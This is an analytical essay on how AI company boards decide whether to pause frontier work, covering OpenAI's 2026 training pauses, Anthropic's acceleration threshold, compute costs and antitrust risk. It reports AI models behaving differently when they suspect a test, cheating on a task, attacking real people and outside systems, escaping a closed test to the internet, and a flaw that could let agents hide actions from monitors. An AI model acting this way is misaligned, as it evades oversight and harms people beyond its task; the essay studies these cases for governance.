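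Setting out the argument this way helps directors find its weak points. Suppose refusals fail to stop 10% of dangerous requests and monitors miss 10% of those they check. Then 1% of dangerous requests get through if the two failures are unrelated, but as many as 10% do if the same disguise gets past both safeguards. Directors can ask which figure managers have assumed, and whether anyone has tested the two safeguards together, without understanding the technology.

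In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. Such a requirement would partly fill the gap left by rules that apply only to releases. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each level of ability.

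### From 2023 to 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first frontier AI safety policy to September 2023, the month Anthropic published its own. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did.

The early tests were also more specific. Anthropic specified evaluations in advance and left a safety margin below the dangerous level. In October 2024 it replaced these evaluations with a requirement that managers argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. This change gave managers more freedom.

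The February 2026 rewrite changed what Anthropic promises. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which call for a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. Anthropic will try to promote those recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In return, it publishes much more about risk than it did in 2023, including regular risk reports and goals for improving its safeguards.

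Under OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, the company could release only models that it rated as medium risk or lower after adding safeguards. The 2025 version dropped the low and medium ratings and required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risks. Both versions left OpenAI's own staff to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic's earlier policy made an unconditional promise that a director could cite when arguing to delay a model. Under the current policy, a director who wants a delay would usually have to persuade colleagues that the risks outweigh the benefits. The published reports provide better material for that argument, but when the evidence is disputed, the loss of the promise probably matters more.

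### What rivals are doing

Both policies now let a company take its competitors' conduct into account. In the expected-cost rule, this conduct mainly affects r, the share of the risk that a delay removes. If people who want to misuse a model can easily use a rival's instead, delaying the release may remove only 1% of the risk rather than 10%. With the same invented costs, the break-even probability then rises from 2% to 20%, and even the worried director votes for release.

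OpenAI may relax a safeguard if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system of High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must also find that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic needs the approval of its board and the trust when it relies heavily on the argument about other companies' AI. It must then describe its rivals' models and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public. It has also promised to delay highly capable models in two situations:

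- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

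Since November, when Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, these two promises have depended mostly on what it knows about its rivals. If it is unsure about its rivals, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its leaders.

The argument for such terms is that a pause could hand the lead to a less careful company. The danger is that every company can use the same argument. If two companies each release a dangerous model because the other is about to, each can truthfully say that its release added little danger, although together they created all of it. The requirement that the board and the trust approve the argument is therefore one of the most valuable parts of Anthropic's policy. Directors could use it to ask whether the rival's model exists and is as dangerous as managers think.

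### When models suspect a test

All these standards except a pure appeal to expert opinion rely on tests, and on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption is becoming harder to defend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

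A model can consider that possibility without acting differently, so the figure does not prove the results wrong. But very few runs remain that could show how the model behaves without that suspicion.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an AI judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so a director reading the results would not know how far to discount them.

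A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence stating that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

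In the worked example, this problem could make the new test useless. If dangerous models often recognise the test and behave well, it might catch 20% of them instead of 80%, with the same rate of false alarms. A clean result would then lower the worried director's estimate only from 5% to 4.5%, and an alarm would raise the doubtful director's only to 1%, so neither result would change either director's vote.

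Bad behaviour in a test is still substantial evidence. In July 2026, during a UK AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model often reasoned, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think that nothing is real. A board should therefore be more reluctant to excuse a bad result because the model knew it was a test than to doubt a good result for the same reason.

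OpenAI's framework covers a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real conditions. Testers must find a way around it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. Monitoring models in use is another safeguard, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch bad behaviour are eroding, some faster than they had expected.

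### Acting on an expert's warning

If tests are unreliable, a board might act on a credible expert's warning without waiting for test results to confirm it. Supporters of this standard point out that some dangers are hard to measure. OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for dangers that meet several conditions, one of which is that it can measure them. It therefore has no such threshold for a model's tendency to undermine its own safeguards, a danger it is still researching. An experienced researcher may recognise a danger of this kind years before anyone has a good test for it. If the harm would be irreversible, a board that waits for the test could act too late to prevent it.

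Opponents of stopping work whenever a respected researcher is alarmed answer that there will nearly always be a warning. Suppose 100 qualified experts examine each new model, and each has a 2% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. If they judge independently, 87% of safe models will draw at least one false alarm. Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI already differ enormously, so a board that followed this rule might never release anything. The rule would also give great power to whoever decided which experts were credible.

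Supporters can reply that a warning does not have to trigger a halt. The board could ask the expert how the harm would happen, what evidence supports the warning and what result would lead them to withdraw it. These questions would screen out vague warnings, and a specific one would justify a small step, such as the week-long test that both directors in the example wanted.

Opponents can also reasonably reply that the costs of cheap steps add up. A company that released twelve models a year and lost a week to each false alarm would lose about ten weeks, or $1.6 billion at the invented rate. Managers who wanted to avoid the delay could also dismiss warnings as vague.

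Still, the supporters' reply seems right for small steps. A board can demand less evidence for a week's delay than for a three-month one, and it can ask for a second expert who has not relied on the same data. If no available test can check a warning, a short delay would teach the directors little about it, and they would have to vote on their own estimates of the probability.

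## Decisions to pause or continue in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice paused work on its most advanced models. Anthropic continued its work after announcing that it had met a capability threshold. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. These decisions are more direct evidence of how companies respond to danger than their written policies. The table gives the same five facts about each decision and about a release OpenAI withheld in September.

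| Decision | Trigger | Evidence available | Who decided | Action and length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face; tests of Astra | A past incident and preliminary test results | Not disclosed | Two-week pause in some training; largest run held for longer | Research delays; extra computing for monitoring |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | A past incident | Not disclosed | Pause in training and evaluation until 1 October | A "competitive cost", with no figure |
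| OpenAI, late September | Safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | The company's own assessment | Not disclosed | Release withheld | Not disclosed |
| Google DeepMind, October | A review of AI's effect on its research | Internal scores and coding data | Not disclosed | No pause announced | None known |
| Anthropic, 10 November | Expected acceleration of its research | Forecasts and its overall rate of progress | Not disclosed | No pause announced | None known |

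### OpenAI's August pause

After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided case by case which jobs could restart. OpenAI described these steps in its statement of 18 August.

Meanwhile, the company had received worrying test results for Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and slowed the model down. Axios (2026) suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold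 only on 1 September, 25 days after it had acted on uncertain evidence.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader measure, a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, during which it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It gave no start or end date but described the pause in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it only when it was over or nearly over.

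OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. It said it would first use smaller runs to study how models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence would be enough or when the largest run might start.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that Altman told *TIME* the decision was not about a single incident. OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" and were advancing faster than the company expected. In the August statement, OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its internal research. The attack, the Astra tests and the pace of progress were all reasons to pause, and outsiders cannot tell whether any one of them would have been enough.

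OpenAI said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Over a year, that would equal the computing for 73 days of the monitored work, so the permanent safeguard may well cost more than the two-week pause did. Deutscher (2026) suggests in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* that OpenAI might eventually have to raise its prices.

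During the pause, OpenAI could still sell the models it had already released, which limited the immediate loss of revenue. The pause also delayed Astra only briefly. Fortune (2026) reports that the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, within three weeks of the August statement.

### The September pause and the conditions for restarting

The September pause was wider, covering training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident.

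A model had reached a network it was not supposed to reach, so OpenAI could investigate how that had happened and did not need to forecast anything. The incident came only two months after the Hugging Face attack and showed that the barriers around the model were weaker than OpenAI had intended, though it did not prove that a catastrophe was likely.

The public first heard a different account of the timing. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, places the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed on Friday 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The pause had already been running for five days by then. Readers who relied on the order of the announcements would probably have attributed the pause to the wrong incident.

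OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. Before restarting, it moved frontier training away from the live internet and had teams of AI agents attack the new barriers. BNN Bloomberg reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in a data compression tool that many other organisations use, and that the company fixed them.

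These conditions are more concrete than a promise to be careful, and directors could have checked whether managers had met them. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself. On 22 October two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

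On 28 September, in the middle of this pause, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before a frontier training run continues. Directors could approve or reject such documentation before a restart. It would also record the case for restarting, which they could later compare with what happened.

During the same period, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This decision was about the safety of a finished model, so it is closer than either training pause to the cases that OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to decide.

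### Whether OpenAI's directors took part

OpenAI has not said publicly whether its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Foundation's board or the company's board decided on either pause, was consulted about it or was informed beforehand. In its August statement, the company used "we" throughout and mentioned its safety, security and research teams, but no director or committee. Neither the Associated Press report on the September announcement nor the Reuters report on the restart attributed the decisions to a board.

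OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests that managers made these decisions. It leaves decisions on safeguards to the company's leaders, while the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "provides oversight". Altman's public explanations are also consistent with management making the decisions. In ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), he says the company "will act unilaterally" on safety until the industry agrees on shared standards.

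The committee may still have played an important part. The OpenAI Foundation describes its remit as safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI", which should include training. If managers told the company's board about the pauses, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was entitled to hear about them too, under the observer rights that Fortune (2025) reported. Kolter's testimony that the committee had twice requested delays is not evidence of its role in the pauses, because he testified in May, before either one.

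OpenAI's silence about the committee is weak evidence that the committee did not order the pauses. The company had good reason to publicize an active safety committee in August and September, when its controls were under heavy criticism, and it had announced that the SSC would oversee the Hugging Face investigation. But companies often keep directors' deliberations private, and outsiders could not tell whether the committee had privately urged managers to pause or had learned of the decision from the news.

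Directors on a part-time committee could not have made some of these decisions in time. Under the August monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A committee can still decide in advance who may give that order, and protect staff whose order proves unnecessary.

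A board committee has much more time to review a restart than a halt. During the 11 days of the September pause, the SSC could have met, questioned the engineers and asked to see what the attacking agents had found. Whether it did so would be better evidence of its influence than whether it ordered the original halt. OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart.

### Anthropic's threshold statement

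On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet the threshold.

Anthropic was relying partly on evidence. Five days earlier, METR had published its estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic had internal data that outsiders could not see. But the danger was still in the future. Faster research becomes catastrophic only if it produces models that people cannot test or control in time, and informed people disagree about how likely that is.

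Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to stop at the threshold. The main consequences of passing the threshold are Anthropic's two promises to delay, which depend on its lead over rivals and on the rivals' safeguards, and a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on the model.

The review rule is awkward to apply here because Anthropic judged the threshold met based on what it expected of future models. The rule covers a model that the company has concluded is past the threshold, but Anthropic had said that its finding did not rest on current models. Managers could argue that no outside review is due until such a model exists. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could remove the doubt by requesting a review itself, which it may do for any risk report.

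There is no public evidence that the trust or the board made such a request after the statement, sought a delay or objected to the company's plans. It is also unclear who concluded that Anthropic had met the threshold. Securities law requires a majority of directors to sign a share registration, so the board was formally responsible for the document containing the statement. But the signatures are weak evidence that the board debated the risk, because directors commonly authorise an officer to sign amendments for them.

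Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day before the statement, and listed its shares on 19 November. A critic could reasonably question the purpose of a threshold if a company can meet it, release a model and sell shares to the public within 11 days without announcing any delay. The listing gave managers and investors a strong financial reason to avoid a dramatic announcement.

There is a reasonable case for continuing. The threshold measures the speed of research, not the danger of a particular product, and METR had judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to be low. Withholding Fable 5.2 from customers would have done little to slow research inside the company. Limiting the use of AI in building its successors would have been the action most relevant to the forecast. Anthropic announced no such limit, though it may have slowed some of this work without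 saying so.

The timing can also count in Anthropic's favour, because it put the finding in writing nine days before the listing. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose what investors would consider important, but it might also be tempted to leave an uncertain forecast vague.

### Google DeepMind's answer to a similar question

In October, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

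One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the earlier trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation, not to AI doing the research. METR had considered a similar explanation for Anthropic's faster progress, but was confident that growth in training compute did not account for it.

Both companies may be right, because AI could be helping one of them more than the other. Their statements could also both be true even if the companies had identical data, because Google DeepMind reported what it had seen, while Anthropic described what it expected.

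Coding figures can exaggerate how much a company's research has accelerated. A company can automate most of its coding and see little change in the pace of its research if the slow part is running experiments or deciding what to try. A capability index might not show a real acceleration at first, since an improvement in research methods may take months to appear in a finished model.

Google DeepMind's view may also have changed quickly. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report was about a significant change in the overall rate of progress, so the two statements may be compatible, but the interview would probably have surprised a director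 who had read only the report.

There is no public sign that Alphabet's board reviewed the October finding of no significant speed-up, which gave it little reason to intervene. The report also matters to Anthropic's directors, because one of the company's promises to delay applies only if it has a lead. If Google DeepMind was not accelerating, that was some evidence that Anthropic had a lead, but it falls well short of the "clear evidence" the promise requires, especially when OpenAI was reporting rapid internal progress.

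### Incidents and forecasts

OpenAI paused training twice, both times after an incident, while Anthropic forecast acceleration but announced no pause in response. This suggests that companies act more readily on incidents than on predictions, even when the predicted harm is far larger.

OpenAI's conduct before and after the Hugging Face attack fits the pattern, and allows a comparison within one company. Its staff saw suspicious but ambiguous activity in June and did not stop the test. After the attack was confirmed, the company stopped work across its research systems. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. But signs that look obvious after an attack may have been hard to distinguish from many harmless ones beforehand.

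Astra fits less well. OpenAI slowed that model because of test results, before it was sure the model met the Critical threshold, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its own assessment. No incident involving either model is known to have forced those decisions. Perhaps the important difference is between evidence about an existing model, from a test or an accident, and a prediction about a model that doesn't exist.

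One explanation is that incidents are better evidence. Until July, people could argue about whether OpenAI's test environment would contain a capable model, but after that they knew it had failed. Engineers can also learn from an incident what to repair, which makes a pause more useful.

The expected-cost rule shows how large this effect can be. With the invented figures used earlier, a two-week pause costs about $308 million and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion. If an incident exposes a weakness and repairing it removes 30% of the risk, the pause is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is above

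$308 million ÷ (30% × $1 trillion) = 0.1%.

If a forecast identifies no specific weakness for engineers to fix, and a pause removes only 1% of the risk, the probability has to be above 3% to justify pausing. A careful board could therefore pause after the incident but continue after the forecast, even if it believed the forecast described the greater danger.

A less flattering explanation is that companies respond to embarrassment. When an attack has a victim, journalists report it and lawmakers demand an answer, whereas a forecast rarely creates a deadline. In the September case, OpenAI paused five days before it announced the pause, which is slight evidence against this explanation. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny by then and could expect the incident to become public.

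The companies' rules may also account for much of the difference. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold, while Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research leads mainly to reviews and conditional promises. Each company may have roughly followed its policy. If so, the more important question is whether the directors approved stricter rules for dangers they found easier to imagine.

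Money and timing may also explain the companies' different decisions. OpenAI's pauses were short, and its existing products stayed on sale. Even so, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company describes pausing as a competitive disadvantage. A pause in response to Anthropic's forecast might have had no obvious end, because the company would have been waiting to understand future models better rather than to fix a fault. It would also have begun days before one of the largest share sales in history.

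These cases don't show which explanation is right, because the incidents that led to pauses happened at OpenAI and the forecast came from Anthropic. OpenAI might be quicker to pause than Anthropic, whatever the evidence. OpenAI's September decision was also not independent of its August one, because the same managers had just paused once, found that the company survived, and come under pressure to show that their new safeguards worked.

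Chance alone could also produce this pattern. If two pauses were assigned at random among three cases, the forecast would be the case without a pause a third of the time. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models attacked outside systems, and neither company appears to have announced a comparable halt to training. With those two cases added, the forecast would have no pause three times in five. ABC News notes that the Anthropic and Meta models had been given internet access, on purpose or by mistake, while OpenAI's had escaped a closed test, so the incidents may not have warranted the same response.

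Even this count is unreliable because companies disclose selectively. A company has to explain an attack on somebody else's systems, but it can respond to a forecast by postponing a training run without announcing it. If Anthropic did that in November, the record would not include it. OpenAI's August pause might also have been missing if the company had not chosen to describe it afterwards.

Comparing decisions within the same company would be more useful. If OpenAI delayed a large training run because of a forecast alone, or Anthropic continued after one of its models escaped a closed test, either decision would be evidence against the pattern. Board minutes from a company that had considered both kinds of warning would help even more, especially if they recorded what the directors thought a pause would achieve.

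## Outside pressure, and a comparison with Google, Meta and xAI

If a board pauses work because of a forecast, the company still has to pay for its computers. Prior (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $895 Billion Compute Gamble Casts Shadow Over Imminent $100 Billion IPO* that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, and that analysts have raised the possibility of a junk credit rating. Totals vary with the date and with what they include. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found up to $750 billion in the original share filing and explains that Anthropic owes much of its cloud bill regardless of how much customers use its models.

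Those customers have promised much less in return. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services. Businesses that pay by usage supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, and many can cut back or leave with little notice. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

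### What a three-month pause would cost

Suppose Anthropic stops training and holds back new models for three months. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. If new models would have kept up that growth, and revenue stays flat without them, the pause costs

45% × $16.8 billion = $7.6 billion.

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of the year, or $4.85 billion a quarter. The pause would cost a company the full $7.6 billion if it had to keep paying for those computers, but only about $2.7 billion if it rented them by the week and could return them.

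This difference can change a vote. In the earlier example, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a pause would remove 10% of the risk. The break-even probability is 2.7% if the company can return the computers and 7.6% if it can't. A director who puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% would vote for the pause in the first case and against it in the second.

The estimate is rough. A pause would cost less if Anthropic's growth slows, as the company expects, but more if customers leave for a rival with a newer model, as some might. Computers that are not training a model can also serve customers or run safety research. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). If Anthropic could recover a little over half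 of the $4.85 billion by putting idle computers to other uses, the director in the example would again vote for the pause.

Anthropic could also survive a pause of this length. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November. That money alone would cover payments at the same rate for about 20 months. Mowshowitz calculates that the company already had $131 billion before the sales.

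A pause of several years would be harder to afford, since more than $800 billion falls due later. The board therefore makes part of its safety decision when it approves a computing contract, long before there is a model to assess. Directors could ask for a right to defer deliveries during a safety pause, though suppliers would presumably charge for it. At least $389.9 billion of the commitments is to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). Google and SpaceXAI also build rival models, so Anthropic would be paying two competitors during a pause.

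### Public stockholders

Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, the day after the listing, against an offer price of $83. The new stockholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can push the price down by selling. A lower price would make it more expensive to raise money and reduce the value of employees' shares, and employees can put pressure on a board, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Several suppliers are now stockholders too. Their contracts give them rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares do not, though Zinner notes that this does not show they have used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

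Anthropic has warned investors about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic acknowledged concern about catastrophic risks even "within our organization", and told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

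The filing gave investors less warning of expensive precautions. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A long pause might surprise a stockholder who bought on that basis, even though Delaware law would protect the directors who ordered it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell also expects pressure from customers. She asked in the ABC News report whether American companies would "start to rethink some of those guardrails" as they face Chinese models with fewer restrictions.

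### The competitor argument

Directors who are able to pause may still think a pause would do harm. Anthropic argued this in an essay on self-improving AI, quoted at length in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Anthropic wrote that one company stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to deliberate. It added that a slowdown that let "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

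The argument is strongest when it grants that the pause would work perfectly for the company that pauses. Suppose one careful and one careless company are competing to build an AI that can improve itself. These figures are invented. If the careful company gets there first, the chance of catastrophe is 2%, and if the careless one does, it is 6%. The careful company has a 60% chance of winning if it carries on, so the overall risk is

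60% × 2% + 40% × 6% = 3.6%.

Now the careful company pauses and removes every danger from its own system, but its chance of winning falls to 30%. The overall risk becomes

30% × 0% + 70% × 6% = 4.2%.

The pause has made the world more dangerous, even though the company's own model is now perfectly safe. A director who cared only about preventing catastrophe would vote against the pause. The company might also lose much of its influence over new laws and the revenue that pays for safety research.

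The conclusion depends heavily on two of those figures. A short pause might reduce the careful company's chance of winning only from 60% to 55%. If the pause also halved the danger from its own system, the overall risk would fall from 3.6% to about 3.3%, and the pause would be worthwhile. The argument therefore works much better against a year-long pause than a two-week one. OpenAI's two-week pause in August, for example, barely delayed Astra.

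The other doubtful figure is the difference in risk between the two companies. If both are equally careless, with a 4% chance of catastrophe whoever wins, a pause that makes one of them perfectly safe reduces the overall risk from 4% to 2.8%, even if it halves that company's chance of winning. Each company has reasons to think it is the more careful one. Felstead cites work by Amanda Askell, a philosopher who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and others. They describe the race as a collective action problem in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each believes it would gain by defecting. A board could test whether its company really is more careful by asking an outside evaluator to compare its safeguards with its rivals'.

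A lead also has no value for safety unless the company is willing to slow down and use the time to improve its safeguards. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Karpf's evidence is that Anthropic didn't delay its share sale even though it was winning the race.

Some evidence supports the competitor argument. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risks, published a letter asking every AI company to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

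### The proposed joint pause

If a company cannot safely stop alone, several could stop together. Anthropic wrote in its essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might be able to coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other laboratories. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reports that Altman also acknowledged that competitors might refuse.

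On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators access much like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei proposed that the companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they had. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a more capable group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

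Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Executives took all the public steps, and none of the companies has said whether its board approved them.

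Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and triple damages. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses.

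Their legal theory is plausible. American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example, and a joint pause looks much like one. Felstead also points to a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety. A court might treat the risk of a catastrophe differently from the risk of a badly designed bridge, but a company's lawyers could not promise that it would.

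The design of the pause affects the risk:

- Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.
- The companies formally agree to pause together. This carries the greatest risk, and the features that would make such a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also help prove that an agreement exists.

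The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. A board can therefore pause alone without antitrust risk, but according to the competitor argument, pausing alone is useless or worse. A board that accepts both points always has a respectable reason to continue. Directors should probably be suspicious of how convenient that is, particularly when the measure is so short that the company would lose little of its lead.

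The lawsuit also complicates record-keeping for directors. Under Delaware law, minutes that show a careful discussion protect them, but the plaintiffs in the antitrust complaint treat the executives' questions about legality as evidence that they knew they were coordinating. A board that recorded its doubts about a joint pause and then approved it could help the plaintiffs.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration's term implies that the companies want to keep out competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*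 (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Karpf similarly argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that outside monitors achieve little unless a government backs them with the threat of fines.

These critics have good reason to be suspicious, since companies could easily cite safety as a pretext for limiting competition. But that doesn't answer the competitor argument, which would be just as strong if every executive were sincere. A law requiring all developers to stop at a given threshold would deal with both problems, since companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. Felstead sees no sign that Congress will pass one soon. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Boards could approve shared testing or the exchange of information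 about dangerous flaws well before anyone settles whether companies may pause together.

### The Pentagon dispute

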